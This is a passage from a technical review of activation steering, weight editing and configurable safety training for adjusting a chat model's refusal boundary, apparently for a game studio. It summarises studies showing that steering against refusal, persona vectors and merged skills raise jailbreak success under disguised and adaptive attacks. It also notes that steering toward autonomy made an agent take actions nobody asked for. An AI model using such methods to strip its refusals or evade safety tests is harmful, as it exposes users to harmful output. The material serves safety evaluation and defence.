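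A fixed steering vector shifts every token's activations by the same amount, including those of tokens that have nothing to do with refusal. Sheng and colleagues attribute over-refusal to this uniform shift.

### Entanglement across nine areas of behaviour

*SteeringSafety* is the broadest test of how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others. Its first version (2025) used 17 datasets, and the 2026 version uses 18. The datasets cover nine areas: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours (such as flattery), reasoning, epistemic integrity (honesty and factual accuracy), and normative judgement (moral dilemmas and political views).

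Siu and colleagues compared five methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

| Method | How it finds a direction | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Removes the part of the activation along it |
| ACE | Difference in means | Resets that part to a baseline level |
| CAA | Difference in means, from two-choice questions | Adds it |
| PCA | The main direction in which activations vary | Adds it |
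| LAT | The main direction of difference between random pairs | Adds it, at several layers |

The experiments tested steering towards less refusal, less bias and less hallucination. They didn't test adding refusal, because that tends to make a model refuse everything, and the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. The results therefore provide more evidence about relaxing a safety boundary than about tightening one.

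Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets outside the target area:

Entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Suppose steering changes four off-target scores by −6, +3, +2 and 0 points. The squares of these changes are 36, 9, 4 and 0, which average 12.25, and the entanglement is the square root of that average, 3.5 points. This is higher than the average size of the changes, 2.75 points, because squaring gives extra weight to large changes. Category precision uses the plain average, so it doesn't give them extra weight.

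Squaring also hides whether a change was good or bad, so the 2026 version separates the two. In the example, two of the three changes were improvements, but the one harmful change contributes 36 of the total of 49, or 73% of the squared entanglement. The actual results covered 990 off-target changes, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the entanglement but only 60% of the non-zero changes, so they must have been nearly twice as large as the beneficial ones. The calculation leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harmful.

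The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models:

| Area affected | Steering to reduce refusal | Steering to reduce hallucination | Steering to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
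| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reducing refusal had the largest side effects, and 99% of its effect on social behaviours was harmful. The models flattered users more and did more to prolong conversations. In the worst case, a social behaviour score fell by 76%. Accuracy on moral dilemmas fell by up to 26%, with a large drop for Llama and little change for Qwen. By contrast, only 30% of the effect on epistemic integrity was harmful. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political views, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

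To compare methods, the researchers divided effectiveness by entanglement. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, so an improvement from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. For refusal, ACE and DIM had ratios between 4.6 and 9.7. The other three methods had ratios below 1, largely because they hardly changed refusal. For bias, LAT had the highest ratio, 8.37 on Qwen, but even the successful interventions closed less than 20% of the gap. Hallucination was the hardest target. The best ratio was 1.76, for PCA on Llama, and the worst was −0.96, for ACE on Gemma, where steering made hallucination worse.

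These results exclude any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a condition was met, as in CAST, brought entanglement for the refusal target back to about the filtered level without losing effectiveness. This worked less well for bias, because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions and the condition was met too often. Even with a condition, steering against one kind of hallucination left Llama more biased, worse at moral dilemmas and more willing to answer harmful requests.

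The studio can't learn from the benchmark whether relaxing a model's limits on violence also relaxes its limits on hate speech. Siu and colleagues removed prompts labelled as hate speech from the refusal data so that they wouldn't overlap with the bias tests. They also used GPT-4o to score social behaviours, and its agreement with human raters on those tests is only moderately high, so small differences in the scores mean little.

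### Steering compared with prompting

A studio could avoid these side effects if a written instruction had the same effect as steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two using a suite called SteerScope. It tests 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods target 500 concepts taken from the features of a sparse autoencoder, with smaller samples for the more resource-intensive tests.

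SteerScope has 15 metrics. One scores how clearly a reply expresses the target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

- fluency, and whether the reply is relevant to the instruction
- strict instruction-following, language understanding, general knowledge and mathematics
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- attack success and false refusals

The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

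The researchers divide each loss by the range of its metric and average the eleven results. This average can hide a serious loss on one metric. If fluency fell from 2 to 0.9, a loss of 55% of its range, and the other ten metrics were unchanged, the combined score would be only 0.05.

On both models, no activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without a larger combined loss. The all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's gated steering came closest, raising concept scores by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined losses of 0.11 and 0.12.

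The next table gives results for 50 text-related concepts on the 2B model. All figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2. The last two columns give the loss in English and the average loss in four other languages.

| Method | Gain in target concept (English) | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
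| Gated steering | 1.31 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Difference in means, the usual way to compute a refusal vector, had only a third of prompting's effect and reduced fluency much more. In languages other than English, its losses more than doubled while its gain stayed the same. A studio that tests its gangster character only in English could miss most of the damage to the Korean version.

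Refusal may be an easier target than most of these concepts, since simple vectors change it very reliably. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, which disadvantages methods that work better at other layers. They also tested prompts only on single requests, whereas Lowet and Kurzeja found that system prompts become less effective as a conversation gets longer.

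Some side effects were beneficial. Some weak vectors improved scores they weren't meant to change, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. If any small change could have produced the gain, the vector's direction would not have mattered, so the improvement probably came from overlap between concepts.

### Repetition in long conversations

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, first released in April 2026, examines the damage from shifting activations equally at every token. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion; they did not steer refusal.

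They compared a fixed shift with two methods that first check each token's position along the steering direction. Both leave a token alone if it is already on the right side of a boundary. Otherwise, one method moves it to a target position and the other reflects it across the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the target is at 5:

| Token's position | Fixed shift of 4 | Move to target | Reflect |
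|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The fixed shift moves the last token to 8, though that token needed no correction. Reflection makes the smallest changes to tokens that are only just on the wrong side.

In single replies, all three methods restored most of the lost honesty or compassion, and at the best layers an automatic judge rated coherence at about 87 to 95 out of 100. These coherence scores are high partly because the researchers chose settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. Even at those settings, the fixed shift lowered scores on a knowledge test and on two tests of open-ended answers. Reflection preserved these scores best. Moving tokens to a target did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, ordinary text fell near or below the boundary, so the method often shifted tokens it should have left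 alone. CAST failed on maths questions for much the same reason.

The researchers then ran 20 five-turn conversations to test honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations to test compassion. The fixed shift made the model reuse the most sentences and phrases from earlier turns, and reflection made it reuse the fewest. Coherence scores in the honesty conversations stayed close to normal, but the judge was rating fluency, structure and grammar, and a repeated sentence can still be grammatical. In the compassion conversations, the fixed shift also reduced coherence over the ten turns.

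### COAST: finding a less disruptive shift

Another remedy changes where the shift goes. Nguyen and colleagues call their method COAST, for "collateral-damage minimizing activation steering". The operator specifies how closely the steered activation must align with the steering direction, and COAST looks for the least disruptive activation that meets the target:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record its activations. Multiply each activation by its own transpose and average the results. This gives a matrix Σ, which records how strongly activations extend in each direction and which directions tend to occur together.
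2. Rescale the current activation h and the steering direction d to length 1, and set the cosine similarity q that the new activation x must have with d.
3. Rotate h towards d by the shortest path until the similarity is q. An existing method, Slerp, stops here.
4. Keep the length and the similarity fixed, and move x in small steps that reduce the expected damage, (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h).
5. Restore the activation's original length.

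Take three dimensions, with h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d = (0, 0, 1) and q = 0.6. Suppose Σ makes changes in the second coordinate nine times as costly as changes in the others. The damage is then

(x₁ − 0.6)² + 9(x₂ − 0.8)² + x₃²

The shortest rotation gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), with damage of 0.60. COAST ends near (0.32, 0.73, 0.6), with damage of 0.48. Both results have the required similarity, but COAST changes the second coordinate less, because changes there do more damage, and changes the first coordinate more. If equal changes to each of the three coordinates did equal damage, the two methods would give the same result.

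Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models away from refusal and measuring their accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain vector addition. COAST slowed text generation by 0.9% to 4%.

Slerp did almost as well, so most of that benefit seems to come from rotating the activation rather than lengthening it. Averaged over all strengths, COAST's accuracy ranged from 0.25 points below Slerp's to 0.33 points above, and its steering success from 0.7 points below to 2.1 points above. COAST did better on school maths in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but with 100 questions these differences could be noise.

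The researchers also report a strong negative correlation between estimated damage and accuracy on Qwen2.5 14B, below −0.9 on every benchmark. But they compared several steering strengths, and stronger steering increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so cruder measures of the shift's size might also correlate well with accuracy.

Σ can be computed from specialised text as well as general text. The studio could use its own scripts, which would increase the penalty for disturbing the directions that its dialogue uses most. The published experiments don't test how well this protects a character's voice.

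### Losses that short tests miss

Knowledge tests usually show little damage at moderate strengths. *SteeringSafety* found entanglement of about 1 point for reasoning. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by only a couple of points, though larger strengths damaged open-ended text. Li and colleagues describe changes on MMLU and a trivia test as typically below 5%, even where steering changed attack success. But two of the twelve maximum changes they list are 8.5 and 12.3 points, so calling the scores "virtually unchanged" is too generous.

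Some losses show up clearly in accuracy scores. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered Llama models through individual features and found the worst losses with emotional and creative styles. Steering the 70-billion-parameter model to be motivational reduced its accuracy to 36.3%.

Other damage appears only in longer replies. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, but in a long reply the model builds on text it wrote while steered, so small errors can accumulate. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) reports that summaries deteriorated at high steering strengths. The model first invented facts that suited the steering target, then got stuck repeating words associated with that target. Larger models withstood stronger steering.

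The closest test to the studio's own work is *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), in which a model wrote long fiction modelled on Joseph Conrad's sea story. A judge looked for passages that lost the plot, became incoherent or slipped into the voice of a chatbot:

| Method | Passages with such a failure |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50% |
| Prompting | 44% |
| Fixed steering | 65% |
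| Adaptive steering | 58% |

The model often lost coherence with every method, but it slipped into a chatbot voice almost only with steering. In the studio's case, a gangster character would suddenly offer further help, as a chatbot does.

Steering can also change tool use, although the evidence comes from vectors that were not designed to change refusal. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a vector designed to suppress tool calls did so in all five models tested. Performance fell on tasks that involved time or required working out what the user wanted, but the effect on maths was less consistent. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an agent with vectors for five traits, including persistence and deference, and all five mainly made it act more autonomously. The vector for tool use raised web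 searches from 22% to 88% of the agent's tool calls. If a refusal vector had a similar effect, a character connected to the game's systems could start taking actions nobody asked for, while its refusal rate looked normal.

The clearest comparison for coding is still Lowet and Kurzeja's adapter, which damaged programming ability far more than general knowledge or school maths.

Single-turn safety tests are poorly suited to detecting these effects. *SteeringSafety* limits written answers to 64 tokens, and SteerScope allows 150 for its tests of harmful and harmless requests. Neither includes coding or tool use. No score moved by more than 6.1 points in *SteeringSafety*'s long-context test, but that test is multiple-choice, so the model reads a long text without having to write one.

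The studio would learn more by holding long conversations with the steered character, in every language it plans to release, and counting repeated lines, invented plot details and lapses into the chatbot voice. It would need to run the same conversations without steering, since half of the unsteered passages in the sea story also failed.

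## Robustness to attack and to other interventions

A safety boundary that passes tests on plainly worded requests may fail when someone disguises a request or when the operator makes another change to the model. Some players of the studio's game will disguise requests for fun, and the studio will change the model whenever it adds a vector for a character's personality or merges in a new skill.

Researchers use two broad classes of attack to test robustness to disguised requests. Static attacks put every request into the same prepared wording, while adaptive attacks revise the wording based on the model's responses.

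### Fewer false refusals, weaker resistance

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether steering against over-refusal makes a model easier to attack. They steered four models towards answering harmless prompts that look harmful. To protect correct refusals, they added refused harmful requests to the examples of wanted behaviour and chose steering strengths that kept the two kinds of prompt apart. They then tested 100 harmful requests, both plainly worded and in 25 static disguises. The table gives their results for difference-in-means steering. Safety is 100% minus a classifier's harm score.

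| Model | Harmless look-alikes answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety by 4 points on plain requests but halved its resistance to disguised ones, so testing only plain requests would understate the loss. Four other methods had the same problem. One of them removes the part of the over-refusal direction that overlaps with the direction for correct refusals, but it still reduced safety on disguised requests by 9 to 25 points.

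Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that disguising a harmful request moves its activations close to those of harmless requests. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the model refuses any score above 5.3, suppose a disguise lowers a typical harmful request from 7.8 to 5.8. The unsteered model refuses both versions. Steering that lowers every score by 1 brings the plain version to 6.8, which the model still refuses, and the disguised version to 4.8, which it answers. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a two-dimensional projection of one layer in Qwen.

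Tuning the vector on disguised requests might help, although Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not extend to new attacks. *FineSteer* (2026) reports a similar limit for vectors that add refusal. Fixed vectors gave little protection against types of attack unlike those used to build them, while vectors computed separately for each prompt did better.

Steering tuned without safeguards can also weaken refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built a compliance vector from harmless instructions alone, as a developer might. On Llama 3 8B, the vector reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0% and raised the attack success rate on 400 plainly worded harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. Even a vector that made Llama 2 answer in JSON, a structured data format, raised attack success from 0% to 11.5%. Under an adaptive attack,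 the attack success rate on Llama 2 was 77% without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

Both vectors mainly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of the reply, which usually determine whether a chat model refuses or answers. A reply that starts with a data structure omits the apology that usually begins a refusal. Xiong and colleagues got better preliminary results when they included harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector. They recommend repeating the attack tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

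### Vectors for unrelated traits

Steering vectors for other traits can also change how often a model refuses. Li and colleagues steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy (flattering agreement). They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, both plainly worded and disguised in two fixed ways. Depending on the trait and the model, attack success rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50. On plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points.

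A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering toward it affected attack success. Steering toward sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect. Steering against LGBTQ rights made them less successful, but it also sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models, so it seems to have made those models more reluctant to answer in general.

The vector's similarity to the refusal direction was a better guide. For each vector, the team calculated how quickly attack success rose with steering strength:

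b = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) ÷ 3

They then fitted a straight line for each model, where v is the trait vector and r is the refusal direction:

b = γ₀ + γ₁ × cos(v, r)

| Model | γ₁ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5 | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | −36.5 | 87% |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −125.2 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −180.7 | 91% |
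| Qwen2.5 32B | −193.4 | 88% |

On Qwen2.5 32B, a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction would raise attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to it. A slight overlap can therefore have a large effect, especially in larger models.

The fit is strong, but these figures come from the disguise that showed the clearest effect, and the significance level for the smallest model implies a sample of only about nine vectors. Ong and colleagues found no such link among about 50 behaviours, so the relationship may not hold across a wider range of traits.

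Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap causes the change. With r rescaled to length 1, they removed the overlapping part before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Removing the component along the refusal direction shrank the average change in attack success from its unsteered level by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and 11% in the smallest. The component therefore accounts for only a small part of the damage, although similarity to the refusal direction predicts most of the differences between vectors. The team suggests that refusal also involves other directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that later layers may recreate the component after its removal.

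### Separating the trait from its safety cost

In August 2026, two members of the team published a more effective repair. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, don't assume that the refusal direction is the part to remove. They learn a direction d, of length 1, and subtract the vector's component along it:

v* = v − (v · d)d

They choose d to minimise a safety loss, subject to two limits:

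minimise L_safety, with L_effect ≤ ε and L_false ≤ 0

- L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of typical refusal words on harmful prompts, compared with the unsteered model.
- L_effect measures how far the model's predictions with v* depart from its predictions with the original vector, on prompts that bring out the trait.
- L_false measures how much steering raises the probability of refusal words on benign prompts.

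For each refusal word, the safety loss adds p ln(p ÷ q), where p is the word's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. If p is 0.8 and steering cuts the probability to 0.4, the word adds 0.8 × ln 2, or about 0.55. If steering raises the probability to 0.9 instead, the word adds about −0.09. The procedure can therefore make the model more resistant than it was before steering, if the two limits allow it.

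The procedure enforces each limit by adding it to the loss with its own weight. The weight rises while the vector breaks the limit and falls once the vector is within it, so the operator sets tolerances instead of balancing three losses by hand. The model's parameters don't change. Li and Kasneci call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' conditional steering.

The tests covered vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The seven test conditions were plain requests, three static disguises and three adaptive attacks. The procedure had used only the plain requests and static disguises to find d. Each cell below gives the mean attack success rate, then the worst.

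| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The repair also worked on the unseen attacks. The largest increase in attack success under any of them was 47.7 points, on Qwen2.5 14B at a strength of 1.5, and the repair reduced it to 1.4 points. Across all models, strengths and attacks, average attack success with the repaired vectors was at most 4.6 points above the unsteered rate.

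The repaired vectors mostly kept their intended effect, changing the trait 105% as much as the originals on Qwen2.5 7B, 113% as much on Llama and 88% as much on Qwen2.5 14B. False refusals on XSTest were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level. These results depend on the limits. Without either limit, the corrigibility vector on Llama raised false refusals by 50 points, and the model showed less of the trait than it did without steering.

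Li and Kasneci make a good case that a personality vector's harm to safety can be separated from its intended effect. Their experiments don't cover vectors meant to reduce refusal, which are a harder problem because the safety loss penalises their intended effect. The studio could use hateful requests as the harmful prompts and permitted violent scenes as the prompts that bring out the effect. If refusals of both depend on the shared core of features that Joad and colleagues found, restoring safety might weaken the effect.

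### Combining a persona with a refusal vector

The studio might add one vector for a character's personality and another to strengthen refusals of hate speech. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) shows how such a combination can fail. Zhong and Li steered two models towards a compliant persona, then tried to restore refusal with a second intervention. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful prompts. "Earlier" and "later" refer to layers before and after the one where they added the persona vector.

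| Intervention | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partial reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona only | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona, refusal vector at an earlier layer | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Persona, refusal vector at a later layer | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |
| Persona, refusal vector at two later layers | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Persona, then its component removed at a later layer | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
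| Persona, then a random component removed at a later layer | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

The persona vector almost eliminated refusals, but more than half of the resulting replies were incoherent or gave only partial information. One standard scorer put attack success at 7%, so the steered model would have looked fairly safe by that score. The scores for the third row also conflict, since a safety classifier flagged 98% of those replies as unsafe while a separate measure detected almost no harmful information in them.

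Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal in its earlier layers, and that the persona stops later layers from expressing it. In their headline result, removing the persona component restored refusals to 96.8%, but they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the steering. The 85.9% in the table is better evidence because they removed the component at a later layer, after the persona had affected the layers in between. On Qwen2.5 7B, the persona lowered refusals from 69% to 31.9%, and removing its component at a later layer raised them to 75.7%.

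The persona vector and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 on Llama and −0.28 on Qwen. Zhong and Li take this to mean that the vectors don't simply cancel. But they used a strength of 3, at which the persona vector shifts Llama's activations against the refusal direction by 0.54 times the vector's length at strength 1, so direct cancellation may explain part of the result.

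Either way, the studio can't test the two vectors separately and assume that the combination is safe. If the persona vector acts at a later layer than the refusal vector, strengthening the refusal vector may not help. The studio would do better to repair the persona vector first, then test each character with all the vectors applied.

### Merging in new skills

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested whether plain harmful requests reveal how safe a model is after a developer merges in a task vector for a new skill. They compared six models on 400 plain requests and on a sample of 50 under attack. These are the attack success rates for five of the models after the addition of a maths skill:

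| Model | Plain requests | Static disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 22–24% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 14% | 14% |

Gemma looked the safest on plain requests but gave harmful answers to most disguised ones. The sixth model, Mistral 7B, already gave harmful answers to 65% of plain requests. The team also tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama with two kinds of adaptive attack, and Qwen was more vulnerable to both.

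Most of this weakness existed before the merge, when disguised requests already succeeded 76% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B and 64% on Gemma. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rate rose from 54% to 70% after the merge, though with 50 requests that difference is uncertain. With the maths skill, attack success on plain requests to Qwen2.5 7B fell from about 20% to 10%, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that drop to how their judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

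The team looked for a warning sign in the weights by measuring how much of a task vector lay inside a safety subspace. They estimated this subspace by comparing each model with a public copy modified to remove its refusals. The share was about 0.1% for maths, code, medicine, finance and law. It was 99% for a vector from a model with its refusals removed in the same way, as expected, since a model of that kind had defined the subspace.

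Removing the overlapping part repaired the damage from that vector. On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success on plain requests fell from 46% to 18%, with no loss in maths. But when the team merged in a model further trained to refuse less, the overlap was 0.1% and removing it lowered attack success only from 47% to 45%. The studio therefore can't treat a low overlap as proof that a downloaded skill is safe.

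Merging models with different safety skills can also damage one of those skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma 3 1B to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse disguised harmful requests. Before merging, the first copy was 77% accurate and the second refused 88% of the disguised requests. With each of four merging methods, the combined model still refused 81% to 85% of these requests, but its rating accuracy fell to 12.9% or less, below the 25% expected from guessing.

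The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long in each layer, and its changes dominated the merged weights. Matching the amount of training data narrowed the gap in size, but only one merging method then recovered much accuracy, reaching 20%, and its refusal rate fell to 29%. Choudhary and colleagues used one small model and gave both vectors equal weight. They suggest rescaling the vectors to the same length before merging, which the studio could try if it combined separate edits for violence and hate speech.

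### Who can change the boundary

The security of a steered boundary depends on who runs the model. If the studio hosts the model on its own servers, players can send text and read the replies, but they can't inspect the vector or switch it off. Xiong and colleagues assume this arrangement in their tests. An attacker can attack only through prompts, and the studio can respond by changing the vector, adding a filter or blocking an account.

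For a deployer limited to a closed model, Goyal and Daumé consider prompting the most accessible and effective alternative to steering.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the steering vector. An edit to the weights is saved in the model file, but the holder can alter the edit. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the arithmetic that adds safety to a model can also remove it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) argues that steering adds little to this risk, because anyone with the necessary access already has more direct ways to weaken refusals, including fine-tuning.

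Where the studio runs the model therefore matters as much as which vector it chooses. If it ships the weights with the game so that characters can talk offline, the adjusted boundary still applies for most players, but it won't stop a player willing to modify the files.

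## Comparison with models trained to follow written safety configurations

To steer or edit a model, the game studio has to turn its content policy into labelled prompts, vectors and strengths. With a model trained to follow safety configurations, the studio writes the policy in the system prompt and changes a rule by editing a sentence.

### Training on many policies at once

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA), in which a model is trained to follow a written safety configuration. An ordinary chat model learns one policy in training and tends to apply it regardless of what the system prompt allows. Their training method, CoSAlign, uses thousands of policies, so the model must use the configuration to determine what is allowed.

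The team took about 40,000 prompts from BeaverTails and WildGuard's training data and sorted the risks into eight categories. Each category can be allowed or banned, which gives 256 combinations, and ten templates turn these into 2,560 configurations. The team matched each prompt with four configurations, so that some allowed what it asked for and others didn't. GPT-4o and a version of it without safety training wrote the answers. The resulting dataset has 122,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to the same prompt under the same configuration.

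The better answer is the one with the lower total penalty. The penalty is small for risky content of an allowed kind, larger for failing to address the request, and largest for disallowed content. Suppose these penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3. Under a configuration that allows violence but bans hate speech, a bloody duel scores 0.1, a refusal scores 1, and a duel with religious abuse scores 3.1, so the plain duel ranks first and the abusive one last. If the configuration also bans violence, the plain duel scores 3 and ranks below the refusal. No fixed boundary does well on such data, because the right answer to a prompt changes with the configuration.

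Zhang and colleagues would let only authorised people, such as a studio's safety staff, write configurations, and would have the model's provider review each one. Players would use an interface with the configuration already in place. Without these precautions, anyone who could edit the system prompt could move the safety boundary.

### The CoSA-Score

To measure control, the team combined helpfulness and compliance in one number:

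CoSA-Score = average of h × s

Here h is the helpfulness of an answer, from 0 to 1, and s is +1 if the configuration allows the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The original formula divides the total only by the number of configurations, but the reported scores fit an average over all answers, which is how *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the score.

Four invented answers from the studio's model show how the score works:

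| Request | Answer | h | s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bloody duel | Writes the scene | 0.9 | +1 | 0.9 |
| A bloody duel | Refuses | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| A character abuses another over his religion | Writes the abuse | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| A character abuses another over his religion | Declines and suggests a quarrel about money | 0.3 | +1 | 0.3 |

The average is 0.1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one whose helpful disallowed answers exactly cancel out its helpful allowed ones. The highest realistic score also depends on the prompts. If half of them ask for disallowed content, a model that flatly refuses those and answers the rest perfectly scores only 0.5. The rates of allowed and disallowed answers are therefore more informative than the score alone.

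### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Zhang and colleagues tested eight configurations with 3,200 prompts. Three concern weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the team had left out of training. GPT-4o judged the answers. In each pair of percentages in the table, the first is the share of all answers that were helpful and allowed, and the second is the share that were helpful but disallowed.

| Method | Seen configurations: score | Seen: allowed / disallowed | Unseen configurations: score | Unseen: allowed / disallowed |
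|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% / 2.0% | 0.091 | 14.7% / 2.9% |
| Configuration and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% / 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% / 3.0% |
| CoSAlign, imitation stage only | 0.238 | 47.5% / 17.2% | 0.189 | 40.4% / 15.8% |
| CoSAlign, both stages | 0.408 | 52.0% / 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% / 8.0% |
| CoSAlign, with the model checking its own answers | 0.368 | 45.5% / 3.0% | 0.274 | 36.6% / 4.0% |

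CoSAlign more than doubled the score on seen configurations and tripled it on unseen ones. It also more than doubled the rate of disallowed answers, mainly because the model gave helpful answers much more often. The share of helpful answers that broke the rules barely changed. On seen configurations, it was 8% for the prompted model and 9% after CoSAlign, and on unseen ones it was 16% for both.

Preference optimisation, the second training stage, did the most to prevent disallowed answers. After imitation alone, the model gave nearly as many allowed answers as it did after both stages, but three times as many disallowed ones on seen configurations. Zhang and colleagues could apply only the imitation stage to GPT-4o, which raised its score from 0.264 to 0.361 but also raised disallowed answers from 0.8% to 13.3%.

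On seen configurations, having the model check its own answers reduced disallowed answers by 2.2 points and allowed answers by 6.5 points. A studio that considers a hateful line much worse than a missing fight scene might accept that trade, even though it lowers the CoSA-Score.

General ability fell slightly. The average score on four tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning and conversation dropped from 75.2 to 74.3, and the largest drop was 1.7 points in conversation. Scores on four ordinary safety tests hardly changed.

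### Rules finer than a category

CoSApien, the team's second test set, contains rules like one a studio may want, which allows violence but not severed limbs. Two professional safety testers drafted its policies for a game developer, a film producer, a public prosecutor, a language-learning service and a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. Each policy has 40 prompts, and people rated the answers.

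CoSAlign scored 0.597 on CoSApien, with 77% of answers helpful and allowed and 8% helpful but disallowed. The best prompted model scored 0.363, with 64.5% of answers helpful and allowed and 23.5% helpful but disallowed. That model was a different version of Llama 3.1 8B with less safety training, so the gap can't be attributed to CoSAlign alone. After human raters removed every disallowed answer, the same prompted model scored 0.580, which is a tougher comparison for CoSAlign.

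The result is encouraging because the training configurations allowed or banned whole categories, whereas these policies allow some content within a category and ban the rest. But the score covers all five policies, so it doesn't show how often the model obeyed the rule about limbs. The model also had more trouble with requests that mixed allowed and disallowed content, which make up only 21 of the 200 prompts. A player's request for the goriest possible sword fight would mix the two.

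### A fixed policy above the written one

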